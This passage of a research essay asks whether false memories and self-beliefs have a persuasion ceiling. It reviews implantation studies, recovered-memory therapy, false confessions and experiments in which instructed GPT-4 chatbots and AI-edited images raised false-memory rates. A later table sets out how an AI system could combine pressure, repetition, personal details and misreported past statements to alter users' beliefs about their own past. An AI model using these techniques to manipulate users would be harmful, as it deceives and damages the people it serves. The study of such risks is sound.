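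Brewin and Andrews had already given reasons to think the pressure on participants was strong. Participants can reasonably trust a parent's account, whereas a therapist can't vouch for what happened in a client's childhood and is unlikely to produce a doctored photograph of it. Students also feel considerable pressure to give researchers what they want.

Szojka and colleagues identify several more features of the mall procedure that make a false memory easier to implant. The booklet supplies the place, the plot, the child's feelings and the happy ending, so the participant only has to fill in the gaps. The false story comes after true ones, which makes it look genuine. They argue that a false memory of abuse outside the laboratory would face obstacles that the mall story did not. Most children don't know what such an event would involve, children who have suffered abuse are reluctant to disclose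 it, and professionals scrutinise what they say. In a sample of 500 reported cases of child sexual abuse in the United States, the authorities investigated only 53%, and as few as 17% reached court. Szojka and colleagues accept that real cases may involve suggestive influences missing from the laboratory, but they think the obstacles probably outweigh those influences.

This is a good argument about how often false memories lead to false accusations and convictions, but it is less relevant to a ceiling on persuasion. Cross-examination protects a defendant from a witness's false memory but doesn't stop the witness from forming one, and someone can hold a false belief about their childhood for decades without telling anyone.

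The list of laboratory techniques is more relevant, because it shows that the suggestion was strong in some ways. Few persuaders can fake a mother's testimony. But premise 2 also requires that nobody could add anything that would make much difference, and there are obvious candidates, such as more time, more authority, isolation from other people, and a listener who badly wants an explanation.

The evidence on whether extra pressure makes suggestion more effective is mixed. In Brewin and Andrews' review, an average of 46.3% of participants had some recollective experience in the 12 studies that used guided imagery throughout, compared with 26.8% in the eight that did not. However, participants in the imagery studies did not rate their memories as more convincing, so the imagery may mainly have given them more to describe. Three experiments had people imagine childhood events up to five times,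 and none found a significant effect of imagining on belief.

Extra interviews seem more likely to raise the rate. In Stephen Porter's study, which Drouin and colleagues summarise, 56% of the 77 students formed at least a partial false memory. Roughly 40 students had not formed one when the third interview began, and six or seven of them, about one in six, then did. The prediction that more sessions would produce more false memories is therefore reasonable, although applying it to a year of weekly therapy is a large extrapolation from three interviews.

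Brewin and Andrews concede that therapists may have had "considerably more suggestive influence" than these brief studies allowed. They worry most about therapy in which a trusted person repeatedly makes abuse seem plausible, guides the client in imagining it with details from her own life, and accepts whatever she comes up with. If that combination is more suggestive than anything done in the laboratory, premise 2 is false.

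### Memories recovered in therapy

No ethics committee would let researchers spend a year persuading a depressed volunteer that her father had abused her. Some therapists have done something close to this, usually in good faith, and their former clients' cases are some of the best evidence of what prolonged suggestion can do. *Memory distrust and imagination inflation* describes the case of Sheri Storm, who remembered after months of therapy that her father had sexually abused her and that she had been forced to take part in bestiality and satanic rituals. Other patients of the same therapist remembered similar events. Storm eventually concluded that the abuse had never happened.

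Psychologists call people who recover memories of abuse and later withdraw their claims retractors. *The recovery and retraction of memories of abuse* (Otgaar, Mangiulli et al., 2025) reviews 17 articles about them. In one survey of 40 retractors, 37 had recovered their memories during therapy, and 33 said the therapist had suggested abuse before they remembered any. Retracting a memory tended to take longer than recovering it. In another study, retractors' average belief rating for the abuse fell from 6.09 to 2.61 when they retracted, but their recollection of it did not fall reliably. Some participants in the Irish mall study showed the same pattern after the debriefing.

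A retraction doesn't prove that a memory was false, as critics point out. A woman might withdraw a true accusation because she misses her family. In one survey, 20 retractors reported feeling more social pressure when they recovered their memories than when they retracted them. This counts against that explanation, but it relies on the retractors' own memories of how they changed their minds.

A few cases have better evidence. In 1991, a court sentenced Melvin Quinney to 20 years in prison, mainly on the testimony of his ten-year-old son, who said Quinney had sexually abused him. The boy had at first denied it, but his family, friends and psychologists kept suggesting that it had happened. The son retracted the claim in 2014 and succeeded in clearing his father in 2023. *In a UK sample, EMDR and other trauma therapists indicate beliefs* (Radcliffe and Patihis, 2025) mentions an Italian court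 that found a psychotherapist guilty of causing psychological injury by encouraging false memories of sexual abuse. The therapist's sessions were on tape, so memory experts could hear the suggestions.

Cases like these show that prolonged suggestion can make people believe terrible things about their childhood that probably never happened. They can't tell us how often it does. To know that, we would need

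share affected = people who formed a false memory / people exposed to the suggestion

Surveys of retractors include only some of the people who formed false memories in therapy, and they don't measure how many clients heard similar suggestions. The figure of 37 out of 40 is the share of retractors who recovered their memories in therapy, not the share of therapy clients who formed false memories. If those 37 were the only people affected, the rate would be 50% among 74 clients who heard such suggestions, but 1% among 3,700. We don't know which is closer, and Otgaar and colleagues note that nobody knows how many retractors there are.

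A percentage can also have the wrong denominator. *Recovered memories of abuse among therapy patients* (1995), a national survey of American psychologists, found that about 21% of respondents had concluded that at least one patient's recovered memory was false, and about 50% had at least one patient who found outside confirmation of the abuse. These are shares of therapists, so a therapist with one such patient counts the same as a therapist with thirty.

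Patihis and Pendergrast used a more suitable denominator in *Reports of Recovered Memories of Abuse in Therapy*. They surveyed 2,326 American adults online, of whom 1,082 had received therapy or counselling. They asked these people whether a therapist had ever discussed the possibility that they had repressed memories of childhood abuse, and whether, during therapy, they had come to remember such abuse with no previous memory of it.

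| Did a therapist discuss repressed abuse? | Clients | Recovered memories of abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 217 | 101 (46.5%) |
| No | 833 | 19 (2.3%) |

This seems at first to refute premise 2. The 46.5% rate is about three times the 15% from the laboratory, and the effects were much more serious. Of the 122 people who recovered memories in therapy, 92.6% still believed the memories were accurate, and 42.6% had cut off contact with family members because of them.

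But the survey can't show how many of the memories were false, or whether the therapists caused them. Brewin points out that it did not ask who raised the subject, or whether the discussion came before or after the memory. A client might remember abuse on her own, tell her therapist, and then hear the therapist mention repression. Therapists may also have raised the subject mostly with clients who had good reason to suspect abuse. *False Memories and True Memories of Childhood Trauma*, a commentary on the survey, also questions its method and how far the results generalise.

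Some of the people who reported a recovered memory may also have remembered the events all along and only later come to see them as abuse. Three quarters of those who reported a recovered memory remembered emotional abuse, and what counts as emotional abuse is partly a matter of interpretation. A man may always have remembered his father shouting at him but not thought of it as abuse until he was forty. In a French survey that Otgaar and colleagues describe, about a third of those who first reported a recovered memory turned out to mean something like this.

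Reported rates also depend on how the question is asked. *Repressed memories and the body keeps the score* (Anderson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) asked some of its 1,581 American participants directly whether they had recovered a memory of abuse, and asked others about specific unwanted experiences first. The second approach produced a lower estimate. Overall, 3.6% reported a recovered memory of abuse they had not previously known about, and their average confidence in its accuracy was 75%.

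If 15% were the true limit, at most 33 of the 217 clients could have formed a false memory because of their therapist. At least 68 of the 101 reported recovered memories would then have to be true, or come from before the discussion, or not be recovered memories at all, which is quite possible. The survey is therefore compatible with a ceiling of 15%, but also with a rate of false memories two or three times as high.

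The choice of denominator also matters. Among everyone in the survey who had received therapy, 11.3% recovered memories of abuse. Patihis, Wood and colleagues' *Reports of recovered memories in therapy in undergraduate students* found a rate of 8% among 188 students who had attended therapy or counselling. Both rates are below the laboratory rate, but most of these clients had therapists who never suggested such memories, so neither rate shows much about what suggestion can do.

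We often have some reason to think a retractor's memory was false, but we don't know how many people were exposed to similar pressure. Surveys of therapy clients show roughly how many were exposed, but not which memories were false. Laboratory studies give us both, at least approximately, but only for mild and brief pressure.

### Suspects who came to believe they were guilty

Police interrogations can combine false evidence with far more pressure than a psychologist could apply. *False Confessions*, a research review, lists tactics such as isolating suspects, preventing them from denying guilt, and lying to them, for example by claiming that their DNA is on the murder weapon. Such a lie works much like the relative's false testimony in an implantation study, but a suspect can't withdraw as a study participant can.

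A false confession doesn't always involve a false belief. Gudjonsson (2021), in *The Science-Based Pathways to Understanding False Confessions and Wrongful Convictions*, distinguishes three types. Some people confess without any pressure from the police. Others give in to pressure but know that they are innocent. In the third type, the internalised false confession, the police persuade innocent suspects that they committed the crime. Only internalised confessions are evidence about how far someone can change what people believe about their own past.

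Gudjonsson and James MacKeith introduced the term "memory distrust syndrome" for the state of mind behind many internalised confessions. Suspects lose so much confidence in their own memory that they rely on what other people tell them. This differs from the usual account of the mall study, in which participants mistake an image for a memory. A suspect may have no image of the crime and conclude only that not remembering it doesn't prove he is innocent.

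The British case of Stephen Miller, one of three men wrongly convicted of a murder in Cardiff, shows how this can happen. The police questioned him for a total of almost 13 hours about the killing of his former girlfriend. According to *The relationship of compliance with immediate and delayed suggestibility*, after seven interviews under relentless pressure, he said in the eighth, "I could have been there." He cried, said he doubted his memory, and asked the officers what he was supposed to have done. In a later interview he falsely admitted to taking part in the stabbing.

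The most extreme pressure that Gudjonsson describes was in Iceland, where police investigated six people over the disappearance of two men in 1974. The police had no bodies, no forensic evidence and no credible witnesses. The suspects spent between 88 and 741 days in solitary confinement, and police questioned them for between 17 and 340 hours. Courts convicted all six on the basis of inconsistent confessions, and it took 40 years to correct most of the injustice. People can confess under such conditions without believing their confessions, so the case isn't evidence that all six formed false beliefs, but it does show how far real pressure can exceed that of the two short interviews in the mall study.

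Longer questioning probably makes false confessions more likely. In a survey, American police officers estimated that interrogations usually last about 1.6 to 4.2 hours. Questioning in proven false confession cases averaged 16.3 hours. But this comparison may exaggerate the effect of time, because police presumably question murder suspects longer than shoplifters, and courts and campaigners are more likely to uncover a false confession to murder.

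Some research does measure how common false confessions are within a defined group. Of 2,726 school pupils who had been questioned by police in seven European countries, 13.8% said they had once made a false confession. The figure was about 20% among Icelandic prisoners and 33.4% among Scottish prisoners. These rates can't be used to estimate how often police change what suspects believe, because they include people who knew they were innocent when they confessed. They also leave out people who still wrongly believe their confession, since they wouldn't report it as false.

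The nearest laboratory equivalent is Shaw and Porter's study of invented crimes, which borrowed several interrogation techniques. After the recoding, more students were classified as accepting or imagining the crime than as remembering it. This fits the idea that more coercive interviewing changes beliefs more readily than it creates memories, although one group of 30 students is too few to establish it.

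### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

Discussions of suggestibility are clearer when they separate the share of people affected, the size of the change in each person, the best result so far, and the best possible result. People on both sides of this debate sometimes treat a single percentage as a measure of it.

The share of people affected can be unrelated to how much each person changes. In the Irish study, 14% of participants said they remembered getting lost, but most of them gave up the belief within days of hearing the truth. Sheri Storm's case doesn't help us estimate how many people are susceptible, but it shows that the change in one person can be far greater than any that researchers have produced. A low ceiling on the share of people affected would therefore not mean that the harm to each person is small.

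The highest rate so far depends on how memories are counted. It is 26% for full memories in Brewin and Andrews' review, 46% for the strongest combination of techniques in the pooled transcripts if partial memories count, and 65% in the class photograph experiment by that study's own criteria. An upper limit based on past results should start from figures like these rather than from an average of 15%.

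The ceiling is the highest rate that any method could achieve, and nobody has measured it. If decades of attempts to beat a record barely move it, we have some reason to think it is close to the limit. Implantation researchers have not tried to push their rates up in this way. Most wanted to show that false memories were possible or to find out what causes them, and they had to keep the events fairly harmless. As far as the published studies show, no one has kept adding pressure until the rate stopped rising.

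Premise 2 therefore looks unproven at best. Laboratory rates are good evidence that many people resist the kinds of suggestion tested, but they don't by themselves set an upper limit on what a more persistent persuader could achieve.

### What a confidence interval limits

A confidence interval has an upper end, which can look like a ceiling. Seventeen of the 123 Irish participants said they remembered getting lost, a rate of 13.8%. One common way to calculate a 95% interval for a rate *p* among *n* people, the Wilson method, is

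(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96. With p = 0.138 and n = 123, the interval runs from about 9% to 21%.

This interval covers only the uncertainty that comes from studying a limited number of people. If Murphy and colleagues had repeated the same study with a great many similar people, the rate might well have been as low as 9% or as high as 21%. With a million participants, we would know very precisely how many people say they remember the mall after a booklet and two interviews, but not what would happen after ten interviews or with a different story. The 21% is therefore a plausible maximum for this procedure, but not for persuasion in general.

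### Five attempts at 15%

Researchers in an implantation study usually make one attempt, suggesting a single invented event over a few weeks. A persuader who talks to someone every day could try again with something else. How much this would help depends on why the first attempt failed.

Suppose each attempt works on 15% of people. If everyone has the same 15% chance each time, and earlier attempts make no difference to later ones, the share who resist all five is 0.85 multiplied by itself five times, or about 44%. The share who accept at least one false event is then

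1 − 0.85⁵ ≈ 0.56

or 56%. But if 15% of people always accept such suggestions and the other 85% never do, the share is still 15% after five attempts, or after five hundred.

The truth could easily be in between. If half of all people are immune and each attempt has a 30% chance of working on each person in the other half, a single attempt again works on 15% of people, and five attempts work on 42%.

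| Who is susceptible | After one attempt | After two | After five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, with a 15% chance each time | 15% | 28% | 56% |
| Half of people, with a 30% chance each time | 15% | 26% | 42% |
| A fixed 15% of people | 15% | 15% | 15% |

One experiment with 15% success can't distinguish between these possibilities, because they all predict that result. This is a serious problem for the ceiling argument, because even if 15% were the most that any single attempt could achieve, it would limit the effect of repeated attempts only if the same people were susceptible every time.

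The 56% is the share of people who would accept at least one of five false events, and they would not all accept the same one. Trying five unrelated stories would therefore be less useful for planting a particular belief, such as that a father had been violent, than for making people distrust their own memories.

Real attempts are unlikely to be fully independent. Someone who catches a persuader in one lie will probably be more suspicious of the next, while someone who has accepted one false event may trust the source more or doubt their own memory more. Five attempts could therefore deceive fewer or more people than the simple calculation gives.

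Some evidence suggests that susceptibility is not confined to a small, fixed group of people. Drouin and colleagues report Murphy and Greene's argument that the accuracy of a person's memory varies from task to task, and conclude that there does not seem to be a fixed "false-memory trait." Personality questionnaires have also been poor at predicting who will form an implanted memory. But some people may still be more susceptible than others, and researchers may not have found the right questionnaire to identify them.

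The experiment on Catholic and Jewish students by Pezdek, Finger and Hodge allows a rough check on whether the same people are susceptible to different false stories, because each of the 51 students heard two. Nine students remembered the Catholic ritual and six remembered the Jewish one, or 15 of 102 cases (about 15%). If only a fixed group of students were susceptible, the six should have been among the nine, and only nine students (18%) would have remembered at least one story. If remembering one story were unrelated to remembering the other, we would expect about 14 students (27%) to have remembered at least one. The actual number was 13 (25%).

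That is much closer to independence, but the study was not designed to answer this question. Each story was plausible mainly to one group of students, which would reduce the overlap even if some students were generally more suggestible. With only 13 people, one or two different answers would also change the conclusion.

A better test would suggest several unrelated false events of similar plausibility to the same people, some weeks apart, without revealing the deception between rounds. If the first event works on 150 of 1,000 people, researchers could try a second on the 850 who resisted. It should work on about 128 of them if everyone has the same chance each time, but on almost nobody if the first event already worked on nearly everyone who is susceptible. If half of the original 1,000 are susceptible, each with a 30% chance per event, it should work on about 105. Researchers would need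 several rounds or a large sample to distinguish that result from equal susceptibility.

Blind implantation would make such a study fairly cheap. Researchers would have to ask participants about both belief and memory each time, because people who never form a false memory might still accept one false belief after another. They would also need to vary the apparent source of the suggestions, because people who resist five suggestions from a stranger's questionnaire may still accept one from their mother.

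## What chatbots and generated images have done to people's memories

Premise 3 is that AI systems have no means of suggestion that the laboratory procedures lacked. Researchers have tested how chatbots, edited pictures and fake videos affect memory, and some of these produced more errors than a plain questionnaire did. But most of the experiments tried to change participants' memory of details in something they had just watched or read, like the stop sign in Loftus's early work, and none tried to implant a memory of a childhood event.

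### Chatbots that give false information

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 200 people watched a silent security video of an armed robbery at a shop. They played a short game of Pac-Man and were then randomly divided into four groups of 50. The first group had no interview. The second filled in a survey of 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained false information. One of those five asked about a security camera "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. The third group got the same questions from a scripted chatbot, which moved on after each answer. The fourth got them from a generative chatbot, which composed its own replies using OpenAI's GPT-4.

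The researchers instructed GPT-4 to comment on each answer. When someone accepted a false detail, the chatbot confirmed it and explained why it was important. When someone resisted, the chatbot replied that the answer did not fit the evidence or what most people had said. One participant doubted that any of the robbers had a tattoo. The chatbot replied that this did not match the records, but that a tattoo would have been easy to miss. The participant later reported seeing one.

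All four groups then answered questions about the video on a scale from 1 ("definitely no") to 7 ("definitely yes"), and again a week later. An answer above 4 to any of the five critical questions counted as a false memory.

| Group | False answers on the day | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| No interview | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

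In the same-day test, the generative chatbot misled people reliably more than the survey or the scripted chatbot did. The scripted chatbot did not reliably mislead people more than the survey, so the chat format probably made little difference. The gap between the two chatbots is most likely due to the feedback. The interviewer's supposed authority can't explain it, because both groups believed they were talking to an AI police chatbot.

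Human interviewers can give feedback too, and Chan and colleagues cite earlier research in which an interviewer's confirmation strengthened false memories. Their own experiment had no human interviewer, so we can't tell whether GPT-4 was more persuasive than a police officer would have been with the same instructions. They do cite one comparison between a machine and a person, in which a social robot gave people wrong information before a memory test and influenced them about as much as a person did.

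False memories among people interviewed by the generative chatbot were as common after a week as on the first day. They became more common in the other groups but stayed below the chatbot group's level. The gap between the chatbot and survey groups fell from 14.8 percentage points to 7.6. Errors nearly doubled in the group with no interview, perhaps because the first memory test mentioned some of the false details, such as the tattoo.

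Chan and colleagues also report that people who had talked to the generative chatbot were about twice as confident in their false memories as people who had no interview (1.02 against 0.475, on a scale from 0 to 3). This comparison is probably misleading. Any answer that counted as a false memory scored at least 1, so the average could be 0.475 only if people without false memories were included as zeros. Much of the difference may be because more people in the chatbot group had a false memory.

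*Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), a later study by the same research group, compared a conversation with a written text. In the study, 180 people read an article about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in the UK. Participants were in five groups of 36. After the article, two groups read a summary of it, one honest and one misleading. Two others discussed it with an honest or a misleading chatbot, and the fifth group did neither. OpenAI's GPT-4o produced the summaries and the chatbots' replies, and the misleading versions mixed false points with true ones. Participants then said whether each of 15 points had appeared in the original article.

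Participants who talked to the misleading chatbot had the most false memories and the fewest correct ones. According to the paper's abstract, the misleading summary also increased false memories. But *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that this increase was too small to rule out chance.

The comparison with the honest chatbot shows that chatting about an article did not by itself cause the errors. It is harder to explain why the misleading chatbot caused more errors than the misleading summary. A conversation may take longer than a summary and repeat the false points more often, in which case a longer summary might have worked as well. The misleading chatbot also left people less confident in what they remembered correctly. This may be a mild version of the distrust of one's own memory that Gudjonsson found in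 innocent suspects.

In both experiments the chatbot misled people because researchers had told it to, so the results concern what someone could do with a chatbot on purpose and give little evidence of how often ordinary chatbots distort memories by accident. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are also much weaker than the models of late 2026, so a similar experiment today might find larger effects.

### Edited pictures and fake videos

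In *Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024), 200 people had two minutes to look through 24 pictures, such as a wedding, a politician shaking hands and an astronaut's portrait. They then played Pac-Man and looked through a second set. Depending on the group, this set contained the same pictures, the same pictures with 12 altered by Adobe Photoshop's AI, or five-second videos that Luma's Dream Machine had generated from the original or the altered pictures. The alterations included removing a bride's smile and adding a military vehicle. Participants then answered questions about the original pictures.

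| Second set | False memories |
|---|---|
| Original pictures | 18.9% |
| Videos of the original pictures | 23.7% |
| Altered pictures | 31.4% |
| Videos of the altered pictures | 38.7% |

People who saw the original pictures twice got 18.9% of the answers wrong. Altered pictures added about 12 points to that error rate (31.4%), and videos made from them added about 20 (38.7%). Animating an altered picture may have made it more misleading, but the paper does not list the difference between those two groups among its significant results. Every group saw a label saying that AI had enhanced the pictures, so we can't tell whether the label reduced the errors, but it did not prevent them.

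Nobody in this experiment read a written description of the changes. Other researchers have compared written descriptions with deepfakes, videos in which AI typically puts one person's face on another's body. Gillian Murphy, who led the Irish mall study, also led one of these experiments, *Face/Off* (Murphy, Ching and colleagues, 2023). Her team asked 436 people about real film remakes and invented ones, such as a version of *The Matrix* starring Will Smith. Participants read a short description of each film, and for half of the films they also saw a clip. The clips of the invented films were deepfakes.

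| Invented remake | Remembered with a deepfake | Remembered from text alone |
|---|---|---|
| *The Shining* | 40% | 39% |
| *The Matrix* | 39% | 45% |
| *Indiana Jones* | 42% | 44% |
| *Captain Marvel* | 75% | 70% |

The deepfakes made no reliable difference to the rates for any of the films. The rates are high partly because participants counted as remembering a film if they said they had only heard of it. When the researchers then warned participants that some of the films might be fake, they rated the invented films at about 30 on a scale from 0 (definitely not real) to 100 (definitely real), and the real ones at 66.

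*Can deepfakes manipulate us?* (Ching, Twomey and colleagues, 2025) reports a search for all published experiments and surveys on how deepfakes affect people's beliefs, memories and behaviour. The search found 22 papers, only two of which concerned memory. One was the film study. The other compared invented news stories presented as text, as text with a photograph, or as a deepfake, and again the deepfakes had no clear advantage. None of the 22 papers included a later follow-up, so a sleeper effect, in which people remember a claim but forget their reason for doubting it, remains possible.

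These papers all date from before May 2024, and generated video has improved a great deal since. But better video may not produce many more false memories if Garry and Wade are right that pictures leave people less to imagine. Murphy and colleagues report that in Garry and Wade's study of the balloon ride, 80% of the people who read a description formed a false memory, compared with 50% of those who saw a doctored photograph.

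Fake footage does seem to help in some circumstances. In an experiment described by Murphy and colleagues, people who watched doctored footage of another participant cheating at a gambling task were three times as likely to sign a statement saying they had witnessed it as people who had only heard that the footage existed. In another experiment, people who watched doctored footage of themselves cheating were more likely to believe they had done it. These results may differ from those of the film study because people have little reason to doubt that Will Smith starred in a remake, so a clip adds little. Someone accused of cheating has good reason to object, and footage gives them a reason to doubt themselves. If so, fabricated evidence would be most useful for implausible or unwelcome claims about a person's own past.

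### Why these rates say little about childhood memories

The 36.4% from the robbery study and the rates of 15% to 46% from implantation studies measure different things, so their similarity doesn't show that chatbots are about as good as psychologists at creating false memories.

Unlike an implantation rate, which is a share of people, the 36.4% is a share of answers, although Chan and colleagues sometimes describe it as a share of users. Fifty people each answered five critical questions, and 91 of the 250 answers were false. In principle, these could have come from about 18 people who accepted every false detail, or from all 50 accepting one or two each.

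The spread of the scores suggests that the errors were fairly widely shared. The standard deviation of the number of errors per person was 1.24. It would have been about 1.1 if everyone had had the same chance of an error on each question, and about 2.4 if some people had accepted everything and the rest nothing. This fits the evidence that susceptibility is not confined to a small, fixed group, although the scores cover only minor details of a stranger's crime.

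Part of the 36.4% is also ordinary error, since people who had not been misled gave false answers 10.8% of the time. An answer of 5 on a seven-point scale may be little more than a guess. Implantation researchers look for a description of an event, and the stricter ones also look for signs that the person accepts it as a memory.

The most important difference is how much people had to misremember. The participants had seen a robbery, and the chatbot only had to add a detail, such as a car or a tattoo. Someone who falsely remembers getting lost in a shop has to accept an entire episode of their own life that they had never heard of. The robbery study is therefore evidence that a chatbot can strengthen the misinformation effect, which is easier to produce than a false childhood memory.

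No experiment published by late 2026 appears to have used an AI system to suggest a whole invented event from a participant's own life. The MIT Media Lab, where much of this work took place, lists three studies of AI and false memories: the two chatbot experiments and the picture experiment described above. In one anecdote, a woman told a journalist that her former husband said AI had helped him recover a repressed memory of a babysitter trying to drown him. We don't know what the chatbot wrote, who first raised the subject, or whether anything like it had happened.

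### The laboratory's methods and a chatbot's

Without a direct experiment, we can still ask which of the conditions that help implant a memory an AI system could provide.

| What the laboratory provided | Could an AI system provide it? | Basis for the judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Encouragement and pressure | Yes | Experiment with a chatbot |
| True personal details | Yes, if the user has disclosed them | Interviews with users, and inference |
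| Repeated sessions | Yes, and many more of them | Inference |
| Guided imagining | Probably | Inference |
| Fabricated pictures | Yes, but they may add little to words | Experiments, none with AI on childhood events |
| A relative's testimony | Only by faking it | Inference |
| No contradiction from family | Only if the user keeps the subject private | Interviews with users, and inference |

The evidence is best for encouragement and pressure. Greene and colleagues report that interviewers in the strongly suggestive version of the 2021 experiment by Oeberst and colleagues guided participants in imagining the scene, praised any detail they came up with, and urged them to try harder. A chatbot can do all of this in conversation, and GPT-4 did something close to the praise and the pressure in the robbery study. However, participants in the 2021 experiment also believed that their parents had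 reported the events, and the techniques might work less well without that belief.

Some people already give chatbots the kind of personal detail that researchers used to get from relatives. *Remember You* (Li and Lan, 2026) reports interviews with 26 people in China who had spent at least a month talking to a "deadbot", a chatbot that imitates someone who has died. One woman wrote out the history of her relationship with her late boyfriend, and other users uploaded recordings of a relative's voice. The chatbots then repeated such details to them. Some users felt that their real memories had grown stronger, and some found that their memories of talking to the chatbot had begun to blur with their memories of the person. The study relied on users' impressions and did not check anyone's memories against the facts.

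A deadbot is a poor substitute for a relative's testimony because it can draw only on what its user has told it and whatever it makes up. A real mother can mention a forgotten teacher or a family car, and such details make the rest of her story credible. The deadbot users often noticed when a reply was out of character. One told the chatbot, "Dad, you never used to talk to me this way." Such mistakes could abruptly remind people that they were talking to a machine, though another user excused the chatbot's lapses because his uncle had been old and forgetful.

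Repetition would be the easiest technique for a chatbot to use. In Hyman's first experiment, which Drouin and colleagues describe, 20 students heard about a false event such as a night in hospital or a clown at a birthday party. None remembered it at the first interview, but four did at the second. An AI system could return to a subject every few days for a year. This might produce more false memories, but no one has tested it, and a user might also get bored or suspicious.

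Over a longer period, users may also forget which ideas came from the chatbot. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) tested 184 people who came up with ideas and wrote sentences about them, sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot. A week later, they were worse at identifying the source of work they had done with the chatbot. They did worst when the idea was theirs and the sentence was the chatbot's, or the reverse, and they tended to be overconfident. Loftus and Pickrell used this kind of source monitoring error to explain the mall study. However, the experiment tested memory of who had produced an idea or sentence, and users might better remember who first mentioned an event from their childhood.

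A chatbot can easily ask someone to picture a scene and describe the weather, but we don't know how well this would work. In the blind implantation study by Moldoveanu and colleagues, written instructions to imagine an event had no significant effect. A chatbot could do more than a questionnaire by building on each answer, as an interviewer does, but nobody has compared the two.

People now also alter their own photographs. *I'm happy even though it's not real* (Wu, van den Hoven and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 people in Australia to edit personal pictures from about one, five and ten years earlier with an AI tool. The participants cared more about whether a picture matched how the occasion had felt than about whether it was accurate. They readily changed the surroundings but objected to changes that affected a person's identity, especially changes to faces. They knew what they had changed,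 so the pictures had not deceived them. Pataranutaporn and colleagues suspect that people will eventually forget making such edits and trust the pictures, which is plausible but untested.

The lack of a relative's testimony may matter less for beliefs than for memories. Participants in the study by Moldoveanu and colleagues only filled in two online surveys, as Dolan explains, and never dealt with a relative or an interviewer. Some still came to believe in events they had earlier denied, though fewer formed false memories. An AI system could use the same method by misreporting what a user had said months before. The study is the strongest evidence that software could change people's beliefs about their childhood without their family's help, but its questionnaires came from university researchers. Users might trust a chatbot less, and could often scroll back to check what they had said.

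The laboratory also kept relatives from contradicting the story by asking participants not to discuss it. A chatbot can't enforce that rule, but its users may keep the story to themselves anyway. Some of the people Li and Lan interviewed valued their deadbot because it was private, and hid their use of it. But they were grieving, and people who use a chatbot for recipes or homework may readily ask their mother whether a story is true.

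Taken literally, premise 3 has held up so far. Every technique in these experiments was also available to a human interviewer or a skilled photo editor, and deepfakes have not been more effective than plain text in the few direct comparisons. But an AI system could combine these techniques with a long record of what someone has said, and keep using them for months at little cost. That would be a more intensive use of familiar methods, and we can't predict its effect from false-memory rates measured after two or three interviews. A first test would be to have a chatbot and a human interviewer suggest the same invented childhood event to separate groups, while a third group only reads about it.

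## Beliefs about one's own character, motives and condition

Premise 4 is that people's other beliefs about themselves are no easier to change than their memories. Self-knowledge, meaning what a person believes correctly about themselves, includes traits, motives, preferences and mental condition as well as past events. An AI system that can't make a man falsely remember getting lost in a shop might still convince him that he is a genius, or that he left his wife out of fear.

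People remember a false event only if they form images of it that they mistake for recollection, but they can believe a false account of their motives just because it seems to fit. Suppose a chatbot tells a woman that she quit her job because she was afraid of succeeding. She can't search her memory for the sights and sounds of that fear, as she could if it told her she had once ridden a donkey. She can only judge whether the explanation sounds like her, and many false explanations would.

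| Kind of belief | A possible false suggestion | What the person can check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Past events | You got lost in a shop when you were five | Whether a scene comes to mind, relatives, records |
| Traits | You are unusually empathetic | Remembered occasions, people who know them well |
| Motives | You quit because you were afraid of succeeding | Mostly whether the explanation seems to fit |
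| Preferences | You liked the other one better | How they react to the options now |
| Mental condition | You are thinking more clearly than ever | How they feel, other people's observations, a clinician |

Researchers also find it harder to tell when such beliefs are false. A mother can usually confirm that her daughter never got lost in Dunnes Stores, but nobody can confirm that the daughter did not fear success. Most of the studies below therefore measure whether people's beliefs changed, and only some can show whether the beliefs became less accurate.

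### Reasons people give for their own choices

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued, in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, that people often can't observe the causes of their own behaviour. In one of their studies, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone who was asked about it denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their behaviour largely by working out what would plausibly have caused it, much as an onlooker would.

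Choosing between stockings on a table is a poor model for deciding to leave a marriage, which most people think about for months. The shoppers also came up with their false reasons themselves, without anyone persuading them. But if people judge their own motives by how plausible they seem, a persuader only needs to suggest a plausible one.

In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) complained that nobody was continuing the experiments in Nisbett and Wilson's article, though it was perhaps the most cited in recent research on consciousness. They continued the work with a procedure they called choice blindness. In the first version, reported in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), 120 people looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women and chose the more attractive face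 in each. On six trials, the researcher then handed them a photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On three of those six, the researcher used sleight of hand to give them the rejected face instead of the chosen one.

Participants pointed out the swap on only 13% of these trials, according to *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025). On the other trials, they mostly accepted the photograph and gave reasons for preferring a face they had just turned down.

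Neither experiment measured how often people accept a false motive from someone else, so neither gives a rate to compare with the 15% for full false memories. But they remove the main reason to expect a similar limit, because people can accept a false motive without a convincing scene to go with it.

### Reversed opinions

Accepting the wrong photograph is only a momentary mistake unless it changes what people like afterwards. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) looked for such changes in political opinions. During a Swedish general election campaign, they secretly altered people's survey answers to favor the opposing side. Participants noticed at most 22% of the alterations.

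In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) followed people for a week. The researchers asked 140 people at Lund University to mark on a tablet how much they agreed with 12 statements, such as that all elementary school pupils should get free help with homework. An experimenter then went over four of the answers with each participant. The software had moved two of these to the other side of the scale. Participants could change any answer that looked wrong, and they corrected 48% of the altered ones.

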